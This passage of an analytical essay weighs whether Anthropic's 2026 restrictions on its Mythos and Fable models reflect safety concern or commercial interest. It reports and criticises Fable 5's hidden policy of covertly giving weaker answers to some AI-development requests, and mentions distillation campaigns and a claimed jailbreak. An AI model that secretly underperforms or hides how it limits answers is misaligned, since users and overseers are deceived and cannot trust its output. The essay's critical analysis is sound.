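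A shortage of chips may well have helped keep the April release small, but it doesn't explain the choice of users as well. A company short of chips could have sold access to whoever paid most, without restricting buyers to cybersecurity. A shortage also can't explain the limits that remained after June. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model at the same price, so if Anthropic had enough computers to sell Fable to the public, a lack of computers wasn't what kept the public from buying Mythos.

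### Lost sales and imitation by rivals

Amodei's main reply to the charge is that caution cost Anthropic money. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports an October post in which Amodei listed nine safety decisions that he said had hurt the company commercially. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February and did not make them generally available until June. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", he wrote. He added that rivals sometimes use Anthropic's strict biology limits as a selling point against it.

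Giving up profit is better evidence of sincerity than a press release is, but how much better depends on the alternatives. A company that cares about both money and safety will withhold a model if

P + S > L

where P is what it expects to gain from publicity, S the value it places on the harm avoided, and L the profit it loses by waiting. Suppose, with invented figures, that L is $500 million and P is $200 million. A decision to withhold the model then shows that the company values the safety benefit at more than $300 million. If it could have served only a few customers anyway, L might be $150 million. Publicity alone would then justify waiting, and the decision would reveal nothing about S.

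So the computing-power explanation weakens Amodei's reply even if it is only partly true. Nobody outside Anthropic knows any of the three amounts. Marcus says the company's valuation rose sharply after the announcement, which suggests that P was not small, but much else was happening in Anthropic's business that spring.

Fear also has drawbacks as advertising. Platformer cites a survey in which most voters thought AI was advancing too quickly. Willison (2026) quotes remarks from August in which Amodei blamed the public's dislike of AI on a long-standing distrust of companies and governments, not on leaders' warnings. Amodei also rejected the idea of a "glitzy marketing campaign". But warnings that alarm voters can still impress investors and corporate buyers, and the charge is mostly about those two audiences.

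Defenders of Anthropic can also cite the similar limits its rivals adopted, though these may not show that the danger was real. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) describes GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered in May to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure, and Google later set up its own partner programme. If the danger was real, other companies would have found it in their own models and responded in much the same way, but they would also have copied a successful way to advertise. If the chance of imitation was, say, 80% in either case, seeing it happen should not change one's view of whether the warnings were marketing.

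Some of the rivals' actions are harder to explain as copied publicity. OpenAI paused training runs while it strengthened its security for Astra, and Moonshot released a model that scored lower on hacking than the version it had trained without cuts. Both companies announced these steps and may have won some praise for them, but they gave up research time or performance.

### Four explanations compared

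The table shows what each explanation predicts about the Mythos release and what happened. A company can have several of these motives at once.

| | Sincere belief in the risk | Publicity | Limited computing power | Protecting market share | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Release when safeguards are ready | Dramatic announcement, then release while interest is high | Release when capacity grows | Release when rivals catch up | Announced in April; public version with new safeguards in June, after a data-centre deal and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 |
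| Access | Those who maintain important software | Famous companies, few sceptical testers | Few users, perhaps the highest bidders | Big customers and allies, no rivals | 11 launch partners, including Google; over 40 other organisations; UK government testers |
| Price | Low for defenders | Low or free for prominent partners | High, then falling | Low enough to win customers' loyalty | Up to $100 million in credits, then $25/$125; successors at $10/$50 |
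| Disclosure of evidence | As much as is safe, failures included | Striking successes, few failure rates | No clear expectation | Little that would help rivals | Long system card, hashes and some failure rates; no false-alarm rate for unfiltered output |
| Conduct when the limit becomes costly | Keep it while the danger lasts | Drop it once it hurts sales more than it helps the brand | Drop it once there is capacity | Keep it for rivals, relax it for customers | General sale with hacking blocked; fewer blocks only for vetted users, still true in October |

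The timing hardly helps distinguish safety motives from commercial ones. Anthropic said its safeguards were ready in June, but by then it also had a close competitor, expected more computing power and was preparing to sell shares. 9to5Mac's *Anthropic expands Glasswing as it promises public Claude Mythos-class model releases* (2026) noted that the news came one day after the company announced plans to go public. Anthropic's silence between February and April counts slightly against the publicity explanation, and the first public warning reached the press through an accidentally leaked draft, which Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* describes. But companies often keep a product secret until they are ready to announce it.

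The list of partners also fits several explanations. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run software that much of the world depends on, but they are also famous companies that sell Anthropic's models through their cloud services. Google's inclusion is evidence against the idea that Anthropic simply wanted to keep the model from competitors. The open-source maintainers are somewhat better evidence of a security purpose, because they bring in little money or prestige. In June Anthropic planned to expand the programme to about 200 partners, according to CTV News' *Anthropic Mythos access to grow four-fold to about 200 Glasswing partners*. A company might do this because it was worried about the danger, wanted publicity or had new data centres.

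Anthropic's disclosures give evidence both for and against the charge. The company published the runs that found nothing critical and committed itself to evidence that others could check later, which a company interested only in publicity had little reason to do. But it left out the false-alarm rate for the unfiltered output, and security doesn't explain why, because the rate would have given attackers almost no help. A publicity motive explains the omission better, though perhaps nobody had measured the rate, since checking thousands of reports by hand takes a long time.

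Anthropic kept blocking hacking requests after it had the capacity to sell the model widely, and this is the most informative fact about its motives. The blocks annoyed paying customers and gave rivals a selling point. If publicity had been the whole purpose, a lighter filter would have preserved most of the image and lost less business. Sincere belief in the danger explains the blocks better than publicity or limited capacity does, but Anthropic may also have had a commercial motive, since a single widely reported attack with Claude could damage its business for years.

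### Why motives don't settle the question

Rejecting a claim because the speaker profits from it is a fallacy, since the profit doesn't affect whether the claim is true. A locksmith who tells you that your front door is easy to open may be hoping to sell you a new lock, which is a reason to want a demonstration. If the locksmith then opens the door in ten seconds, the hope of a sale no longer matters.

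Anthropic stands to gain from the story, which is a good reason to discount its unsupported estimate of thousands of serious flaws, but not the British tests or the bugs that Mozilla fixed. Altman and Dresser's claim that Anthropic's warnings were marketing deserves similar skepticism, because they were competing with Anthropic for customers.

Sincere warnings can also be wrong. Virologists with no model to sell expected 40% of novices with AI models to complete Active Site's laboratory tasks, but about 5% did. A company founded by people who worry about AI will attract staff who share the worry, and together they may become confident that a danger is greater than it is.

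TagTeam, a site that collects blog posts, carries an argument, apparently Newport's, that AI companies' conduct shows their warnings are insincere. On this view, if the companies believed their products might lead to catastrophe, the only moral response would be to stop building them and lobby for others to stop. Since they carry on, they must have other reasons for the warnings.

This leaves out a third possibility, that a company believes in the danger but thinks stopping alone would leave the field to less careful developers. Amodei holds roughly this view and calls his strategy a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that responsible development is possible and so raises the standard for everyone. The belief may be wrong or convenient, but it is coherent. He says the strategy works only if Anthropic stays at the frontier, so even if Anthropic is wholly sincere, it needs customers,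 investors and attention as much as its competitors do.

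## Limits on building rival AI models and the charge of protecting market share

Amodei's strategy requires Anthropic to stay at the frontier, so the company has a commercial reason, as well as a safety reason, to keep its models from helping competitors. Both reasons support its rules against building rival models, copying Claude and using Fable for advanced AI development. Its decision to store business customers' data for 30 days could also serve either purpose.

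### The contract ban on competitors

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid business customers to use Claude "to build a competing product or service", which includes training competing AI models. Customers may not help anyone else do so either, and Anthropic may suspend a customer it reasonably believes is breaking the rule.

OpenAI bars business customers from using outputs to develop models that compete with its products, apart from a "Permitted Exception". Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* forbid using the service to develop competing models. Anthropic's clause is broader because it covers competing products of any kind.

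The clause's breadth matters more as Anthropic enters its customers' markets. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers* notes that Anthropic now competes directly with companies such as Thomson Reuters in legal and financial software. Read literally, the clause could put a legal-software company in breach for using Claude to improve its own product, although enforcing it that way would drive away customers Anthropic wants.

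Anthropic gives both a safety reason and a commercial one for banning customers from training competing models on Claude's outputs. *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* says that these models won't have Claude's safeguards and that Anthropic can't monitor how people use them. It also says that customers who train them are using Anthropic's investment to build direct competitors. Customers may still train tools that don't compete with Claude, such as systems for summarising text or detecting the mood of a review.

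Whether a model is banned depends more on whether it competes with the developer's products than on how dangerous it is. The ban covers even a small, weak general-purpose chatbot that poses no risk of mass deaths.

TBPN Digest's *xAI staff were using Anthropic's Claude via Cursor* (2026) reports that Anthropic enforced its terms against a rival in January by cutting off staff at xAI, who had been using Claude through a code editor. Any software company might object to a direct competitor using its product, so the episode reveals little about whether safety was a motive.

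### Distillation

Distillation means sending a stronger model many prompts, recording its answers, and training another model to give similar ones. Companies often distill their own models to make cheaper versions, and Fortune (2026) quotes Anthropic calling distillation a "widely used and legitimate training method".

In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude without permission. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges. The campaigns allegedly targeted reasoning, coding and software tool use, which Anthropic considers Claude's main advantages over other models.

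Critics saw the complaint as hypocritical. SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion after a judge ruled that it had illegally downloaded millions of books. The settlement makes Anthropic less sympathetic, but it is irrelevant to whether copied models are dangerous.

Copyright law probably gives Anthropic little protection against distillation. *License to Distill*, an analysis by the investment firm Variant, argues that the company likely has no valid copyright in Claude's answers. Even if it had one, the distiller could argue that learning patterns from the answers is fair use. Anthropic therefore depends on contracts, account bans and technical barriers. On Fable 5, a classifier looks for distillation attempts and passes them to a weaker model. Anthropic justified this in its launch post by citing the danger that others would release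 near-frontier abilities without appropriate safeguards.

The safety argument is strongest if distillation helps open-weight models catch up sooner. In the earlier hypothetical, in which defenders repair 1,000 flaws, if open-weight models took five months to catch up instead of four, the share of flaws still unrepaired by then would fall from about 17% to 10%, preventing roughly $70 million of damage. But Anthropic would also get another month to sell a model with no open-weight equivalent. Because a longer lead brings both benefits, the company's desire for a longer lead is not evidence about its motive.

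Willison reports that in the summer of 2026 Amodei called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations" while saying that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. A company that wanted to eliminate open-weight competition, or that feared all open-weight models, would also have reason to want a ban, so Anthropic's political position is narrower than either motive alone might suggest.

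### Fable 5's hidden limit on AI development

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it disclosed in the system card that the model would covertly give weaker help with some AI development work, such as building the systems that train large models and designing AI chips. Willison (2026) drew attention to the passage the next day in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*.

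Fable notified users when it switched them to another model for biology or hacking requests. For requests about AI development, it would still answer, but less effectively and without telling users. According to the original text, which Stratechery reproduces, Anthropic could weaken these answers by altering the user's prompt, applying "steering vectors" (adjustments to the model's internal activity that push its behaviour in a chosen direction), or retraining a small part of the model.

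Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations used Fable no more than others did, at least 30% of their requests would get weaker answers. They probably used it much more, which would make the true share lower, but the limit could still affect a much larger share of requests from a few research groups than it does of traffic overall.

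Anthropic's main reason was that Fable might speed up developers whose models were as dangerous as its own but had weaker safeguards. It took this argument from its February 2026 Risk Report, where it also admitted that it "isn't obvious" whether faster AI development raises or lowers risk overall. Faster progress leaves less time to study models before they become dangerous, and less time for governments to adapt. But it might also preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states, and bring advanced AI while developers still use today's training methods and before computing hardware is abundant enough to speed progress further. Anthropic considers today's methods less likely than some alternatives to produce dangerous goals.

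This uncertainty is a serious problem for the catastrophic-risk rationale, which depends on a restriction lowering the chance of harm. A restriction on biology requests might achieve nothing, but it is hard to see how it would make an attack more likely. By Anthropic's own account, however, slowing other AI developers could increase the danger.

Anthropic's safety framework did not require the limit either. The system card concluded that the model remained well below the company's engineers and had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic went beyond its framework, as it had when it withheld Mythos Preview, but this time the people it restricted included potential competitors.

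Protests began within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it greatly strengthens the argument that AI safety is hype meant to justify monopoly. Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, found it "appalling" to lose access in an underhand way to the best models for his work.

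Anthropic ended the secrecy around the restriction on 10 June and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff", but it kept the restriction. It said flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and developers using the API would get a reason for each refusal.

### The objection to secrecy

A researcher who gets a refusal can try another model, but one who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may draw the wrong conclusion. For example, if Fable deliberately wrote poor code for a new training method, the experiment could fail and the researcher could abandon an idea that would have worked. If the classifier had flagged the request by mistake, the researcher wouldn't know to complain, so Anthropic would be less likely to discover the error.

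Anthropic's reason for hiding the limit was that people can probe a visible one by rewording a request until the notice disappears. A visible limit has to withstand such probing, so it takes longer to build and usually blocks more harmless requests. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's explanation that hidden limits could be narrower and ready sooner, with "very few false positives". When it made the limit visible, Anthropic warned that false positives might increase.

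The argument has some force, but it applies at least as well to biology and hacking. Anthropic considered the dangers there serious enough for much broader limits, yet it still told users about every block. Anthropic also disclosed the hidden limit in a public document, so a capable rival would have known to compare Fable's answers with those of other models. A small university group was less likely to have the time or money for that comparison.

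Secrecy also damages trust outside AI research. Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, argued that Anthropic had shown it could and would secretly alter its models to get the policy outcome it preferred. Even a bank or hospital that designs no chips could reasonably ask what other requests might one day get weaker answers. Visible limits reduce this worry, though customers still depend on Anthropic to disclose every limit.

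Anthropic's revised system card also calls the original limit one of "our competitive use safeguards", which suggests that people inside the company saw it partly as a rule about competition. This is weak evidence of motive, because the phrase could just refer to the contract ban the limit enforced. The same section reports that early prototypes of the limit made the model fail repeatedly at reasoning, a problem Anthropic says it fixed before launch.

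### The objection to the restriction

Making the limit visible did not satisfy everyone. Willison thought Anthropic should drop this category of refusals entirely. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert accepted that the visible biology and hacking filters were consistent with Anthropic's views, but he considered the limit on AI development the damaging part.

Mowshowitz, by contrast, defended the restriction but called the secrecy a serious mistake. He argued that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to keep others from developing frontier models with Fable, even if those reasons were partly competitive. He seems right that a company may refuse to help its rivals, but having that right doesn't by itself make the refusal a safety measure.

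Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast.ai, objected that Anthropic still let itself use its best model for frontier research. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports his proposal for the reverse rule, under which the leading company may not use its top model for such work but everyone else may. He thought this would stop the frontier from advancing "by definition", but a competitor with access to the model could still overtake the leader and so advance the frontier. The rule would, however, prevent the leader from using its best model to extend its lead.

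The asymmetry Howard identified has persisted. In August 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* that Anthropic did not plan to release an internal model apparently more powerful than Mythos. The company saw signs that models were speeding up research but was not broadly slowing its own development.

Anthropic can reply that the same help is less dangerous when Anthropic uses it, because it takes more care than most competitors. But this argument supports restricting careless developers, while the classifier screens requests by the type of work, regardless of the requester's precautions. At launch, Anthropic offered verified access for cybersecurity and planned it for biology, but announced no equivalent for AI developers with good safeguards.

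The limit also does least to slow the companies most able to build dangerous models. OpenAI and Google can use their own frontier models for the same work, while academics, start-ups and makers of open models are more likely to depend on Fable. Anthropic had argued that a classifier stops the developers most willing to violate its terms, since honest developers already follow them. That is a fair point about secretive rivals, but the classifier also restricts honest researchers whose work resembles theirs.

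After the protest, Anthropic gave more weight to national security. Its spokesperson said the limits would keep Claude from eroding the advantage that America and its allies have in advanced chips and the software that runs them, for instance by optimising an adversary's chips. This danger is more specific than faster AI progress in general, but it best supports limits on users in or working for adversary countries and does little to justify refusing an American university.

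### Thirty days of customers' data

Anthropic also announced on 9 June that it would keep all prompts and answers on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and future models of similar ability for 30 days. Many businesses had negotiated zero data retention, under which a supplier discards their data as soon as it answers a request. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* explained that the new rule overrode those agreements and that no user of the models could opt out.

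The safety reason is that a harmful project can look innocent one request at a time, and a system that discards each conversation can't connect the requests. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gives the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or evading security tools in another.

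Retention can also protect the customer. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), written by a security practitioner, says the better argument for retention is that it helps catch attackers who take over a customer's account and use it against the customer's own systems. Anthropic says it has seen such attacks and caught several only by looking across requests.

The data would also be commercially valuable. Thompson argues that records of real work are the most powerful resource for improving models through reinforcement learning, and that this helps explain why AI companies sell subscriptions so cheaply. He cites an estimate that a $200 Claude plan buys $8,000 worth of use. He believes Anthropic would eventually train on the data if customers tolerated the retention rule.

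Anthropic promised not to use the data for training or any other purpose unrelated to safety, and its business terms forbid training on customers' content. It can change those terms with 30 days' notice, but not retroactively, so business customers would have a month to leave before any new rule applied to them. This makes Thompson's worry less pressing but does not remove it.

Companies still had reason to object, since data can leak, or sharing it can breach a confidentiality rule, even if nobody trains on it. TomAnthony's *AWS Bedrock to require sharing data with Anthropic* quotes Amazon's warning to cloud customers that their data would leave Amazon's security boundary. Anthropic predicted in its August risk report that the policy would be unpopular and could threaten its business, especially if competitors did not follow.

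They did not follow. On 19 August, OpenAI announced that it was testing a system to detect misuse across conversations without keeping customers' data. The system would send OpenAI a narrow safety signal and leave the text under the customer's control. A day later, an Anthropic employee confirmed that the company was preparing a similar system with more than 100 customers, according to The Stack's *New Anthropic safety system will let customers keep control of data*.

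Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the resulting system, which lets a business store the records in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys, while Anthropic's automated systems search them for signs of misuse. Alerts go to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee needs to read the data. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable with zero retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* shows that 30-day retention was still the default in November, although CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* called the change a reversal.

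The new arrangement is better for privacy but may be weaker against a malicious customer, which would receive the alerts about its own behaviour. Anthropic still applies its real-time classifiers and can limit the arrangement to organisations it trusts. The temporary exemption is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's earlier claim that retention was "essential", because it gives up stored records at large companies whose stolen accounts would be especially useful to attackers.

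A company that mainly wanted the data for training would be unlikely to design a system that leaves the data with its customers, so the change is evidence that training was not the main motive. It also shows that commercial pressure can loosen a safety rule within three months.

### Thompson's argument

Thompson has a theory about why these rules fit Anthropic's interests so well. He thinks AI companies face strong economic pressure to deal directly with users, because otherwise open-weight models can copy their technology and turn it into a cheap commodity. The companies also need data from real work to improve their models. A company that limits access to its model, records how it is used and hinders rivals relieves all of these pressures.

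Unlike many critics, Thompson thinks Anthropic believes its own safety reasons, and that this belief makes the company both effective and dangerous. Researchers can work for a profitable business while feeling that they are protecting humanity, so few people inside have a reason to challenge a rule that helps sales. He compares Anthropic to Apple, which has long presented self-serving decisions as good for its users, and notes that those decisions often did benefit users.

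This is more plausible than simple deceit, since people readily accept arguments that favour them. It also explains why evidence of sincerity doesn't settle the matter. An executive who truly fears careless competitors may still fail to ask whether a limit on all competitors is too broad.

But Thompson goes too far when he infers that Anthropic thinks nobody else should build frontier models, and that its leaders therefore want power over everything. A company can refuse to help its rivals without thinking they shouldn't exist. The February report describes developing safety practices for other AI companies to adopt, which assumes that those companies will continue. It also says Anthropic doesn't regard its frontier position as something to preserve at all costs.

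He also exaggerates when he says that every policy that follows from Anthropic's beliefs "happens to be great for business". The biology limits gave rivals a selling point, and the retention rule strained Anthropic's relationships with some of the customers it most wanted.

Thompson also predicted that Anthropic would gradually restrict outside developers' access in the name of safety while offering its best capabilities through its own products. Some developers and investors share this fear. In The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap*, Martin Casado, an investor in a company that competes with Claude Code, expects that eventually only the creators of the most powerful models will have access to them. So far, Anthropic has sold each new Fable model through its API and other companies' cloud services. It also applies its classifiers in its own apps, although it could have relaxed them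 there to favour its own products.

### Which rules would exist without a safety concern

The earlier comparison of what Anthropic stood to gain and lose by withholding Mythos Preview also applies to these rules. Even a company with no interest in safety would adopt a rule whose commercial benefit exceeded the revenue it lost. The AI-development limit affected 0.03% of traffic. If Fable earned $10 billion a year, an invented figure, and Anthropic lost all the revenue from that traffic, the loss would be $3 million a year, so even a slight delay to a serious competitor could make the limit profitable.

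The table applies this test to the main rules. The judgements in the last column are necessarily rough.

| Rule | Commercial benefit | Commercial cost | Likely without a safety concern? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract ban on rival models | Keeps customers from becoming competitors | Very small | Yes; OpenAI and Google have similar bans |
| Limits on distillation | Protect a costly lead | Some blocked customers | Yes |
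| Limit on AI development | Slows some rivals | Small in sales, larger in reputation | Quite possibly |
| 30-day retention by Anthropic | Potential training data | Loss of customers with strict privacy rules | Probably with an opt-out for large customers |
| Monitoring in customers' own storage | Reassures customers at little risk of data loss | Engineering work | Unlikely; plain zero retention is simpler |
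| Broad biology and hacking blocks | Reputation for caution | Lost sales and frustrated users | Unlikely in their present breadth |

A company could also monitor use or block dangerous requests because it fears lawsuits or scandal, so the last two rows don't prove concern for the public. They are still much better evidence of that concern than the first three rows, whose measures cost little and hinder competitors.

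A company that cared only about safety would also have written some of these rules differently. It would have little reason to forbid weak general chatbots or ordinary competing products, and it would want a way to exempt developers whose safeguards matched its own. Anthropic could let an outside evaluator approve exemptions for such developers under a published standard. Anthropic would lose some of its lead over careful rivals but would still deny Fable's help to the careless ones that it says worry it.

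## Conflicts with the US government and the charge of regulatory capture

In 2026 the US government treated Anthropic's restrictions first as too strict and then as too loose. In March the Pentagon blacklisted the company after it refused to lift two restrictions on military use. In June the Commerce Department imposed a far stricter limit than Anthropic's own, and the company had to withdraw its two newest models. Critics also accused Anthropic of using its warnings about catastrophic risk to shape regulation in its own favor.

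### Surveillance and autonomous weapons

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but the two then failed to agree on how the Pentagon could use Claude, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a human decision. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", including the most sensitive military and intelligence work (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

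The dispute was therefore about uses that the law allows. For example, if an agency may legally buy Americans' location records from data brokers, a contract for all lawful purposes would let it use Claude to analyse them in bulk, but Anthropic's terms might not allow this.

The Pentagon said it could not let a private company dictate how it uses its tools in a national security emergency, according to S&P Global. This is a serious argument, because voters can remove a president but have no say over Anthropic's terms, and an officer in the middle of an operation can't stop to ask a supplier what a clause means. Anthropic argued that current models aren't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance would violate individual rights, as Outlook Business' *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety* reports. A supplier can also normally decide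 what it is willing to sell, and the Pentagon can buy from someone else.

In February President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and on 3 March the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The designation went beyond cancelling a contract because it also restricts defence contractors' use of Claude on Pentagon work. Rita Lin, the federal judge who heard Anthropic's case in San Francisco, said the government's actions did not seem "tailored" to its stated concern.

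Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. Lin temporarily blocked one designation in March, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*, and ruled against that designation in August. Fortune (2026) quotes her finding that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance". Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reports that the Pentagon's Emil Michael then announced that the company was still designated a supply chain risk.

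On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The ruling allows the Pentagon to keep removing Claude from its systems (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic said it was considering further review.

The majority held that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing work the department considered authorised. Fable 5's hidden limit on AI development came too late to explain a designation made in March, but it showed that the fear was plausible. Lin's ruling was about why the government acted. She and the appeals court could both be right, since officials can reasonably worry about a supplier and still act mainly to punish it.

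Anthropic's two reasons differ from the catastrophic-risk argument for its limits on biology and hacking. Those limits assume that a malicious customer will use the model for something it does well. Here the customer was an elected government, and Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons on the grounds that Claude would do the job badly. A weapon that misidentifies its targets could kill many people, but this objection will no longer apply once models are reliable enough. The objection to mass surveillance would still apply, but it is based on rights rather than an estimate of deaths. The dispute shows that Anthropic will defend some restrictions despite serious consequences for itself, but it provides almost no evidence about how likely a model is to help someone start a pandemic.

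### The order to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, three days after launching Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a US government export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States. The ban included Anthropic's non-citizen employees (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic could not check nationalities quickly, so it switched the models off for everyone.

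The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable. As far as it could tell, the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The demonstration it reviewed revealed a few minor flaws that were already known.

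David Sacks, the Trump adviser, said Amodei had in effect described Mythos as a cyber weapon. He had a point, since Anthropic had announced that Mythos had found serious flaws in every major operating system and should have expected officials to treat it like a weapon. But that announcement was about Mythos, which Anthropic was withholding, not about Fable with its classifiers. Sacks had also called the warnings self-serving, and if they exaggerate the danger, they are a poor reason for an export ban.

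Anthropic replied that testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. It said every model on the market has narrower weaknesses, so recalling a model over one would set a standard no frontier developer could meet. It also said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without any jailbreak.

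Critics usually make the last argument against Anthropic's own limits. It is strong here if Anthropic described the jailbreak correctly, but it also counts against any Fable block on help that GPT-5.5 gives freely.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out that the government had not published the directive, so outsiders couldn't check either side's account. The Commerce Department ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

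### GPT-5.6 and de facto licensing

Some observers thought the order had little to do with Fable. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggested that the administration was using regulation to continue its feud with Anthropic. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners, at the government's request. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took this to show that Anthropic had not been singled out.

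OpenAI discussed its plans with officials before its launch and received a request, while Anthropic received an order after its launch and had to comply at once. The government may have had both a general policy and a grudge against Anthropic.

When Sam Altman announced the limited release, he called it "bad news" because OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone. The company said it did not think such a process should become the long-term default, according to RANE (2026). On 8 July, twelve days after the preview, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

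The United States does not formally require companies to obtain a licence before selling an AI model. Trump's executive order of 2 June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and stated that nothing in the relevant section authorised mandatory licensing. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) nevertheless called the result a de facto licensing system.

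The government had not published the framework by then. Conner pointed out that this left it unclear which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters for testing developers' claims because the best independent evidence on Mythos Preview came from a British government institute.

In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner argues that companies now behave as if they need a licence, even though no single step created one. Ten days after the order disclaimed licensing, the export directive showed every developer what the government could do to a model it disliked. OpenAI then agreed to a request it plainly didn't welcome, and waited for approval.

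A threat can be enough to make a company comply with a request, even when no law obliges it to. Suppose a company is asked to wait two weeks, which would cost it $40 million. If it thinks that ignoring the request carries a one-in-five chance of a forced withdrawal costing $500 million, its expected loss from ignoring the request is $100 million, so it will wait.

Conner accepts that another administration might have taken the same action in June, and that the executive may need a power to restrict a model temporarily, but he objects to one person holding that power in secret. A president could give one political party's national committee early access to a new model and refuse the other's, or delay a competitor of a company in which his family had invested. Conner wants Congress to require disclosure and review by the courts, possibly with a power to overrule the president.

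Suspicion of the arrangement is bipartisan. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also describes it as involuntary preapproval. Tech Policy Press suggests a modest remedy in which officials would publish the thresholds that trigger a review but keep the tests classified. The government already controls chip exports using public measures such as processor speed.

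Anthropic had asked for a law that would let the government block unsafe models through clear and fair procedures. The government gained that power without being bound by such procedures, which illustrates that a developer that publicises a danger cannot control who acts on the warning or how.

### What regulatory capture would look like

Even a well-meant review can help established companies. On the day Trump signed the order, Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics warned that the review could become gatekeeping that favours incumbents (*White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails*, 2026). Sacks had gone further in October 2025, writing on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting startups.

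Amodei replied that month that startups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He also pointed to Anthropic's support for SB 53, which applies its heaviest requirements only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Regulatory capture means that a firm or industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. The version Sacks had in mind works through fixed costs. If a licence, including audits and lawyers, costs $20 million a year, that is 0.2% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue and 40% for one with $50 million. The large company may be glad to pay if the rule removes a few competitors. If this theory is right, we would expect Anthropic to ask for expensive licences that cover small developers.

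Anthropic's record before October 2026 is mostly evidence against the charge of regulatory capture. When it endorsed SB 53, it praised the exemptions for startups and smaller companies. In 2024 it had asked California to soften SB 1047, an earlier and tougher bill. It wanted the state to punish companies for actual catastrophes instead of enforcing the advance precautions that a company trying to raise its rivals' costs would have wanted.

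In June 2026 Anthropic called for binding federal rules, including a power to block dangerous releases. According to Quartz, it wanted state laws to stay in force unless Congress passed a law at least as rigorous. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* noted that the company was then suing the Pentagon and preparing to sell shares, and described the proposal as an attempt to set the terms of the debate. It surely was such an attempt, but a power to block the most capable models would affect Anthropic before any startup.

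### The bill that leaked

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The harm would have to exceed the thresholds in SB 53, which are 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

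Independent evaluators would register with Commerce, examine developers and their models periodically, and report any imminent danger within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators, provided the fee did not depend on the results. The bill would also override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights.

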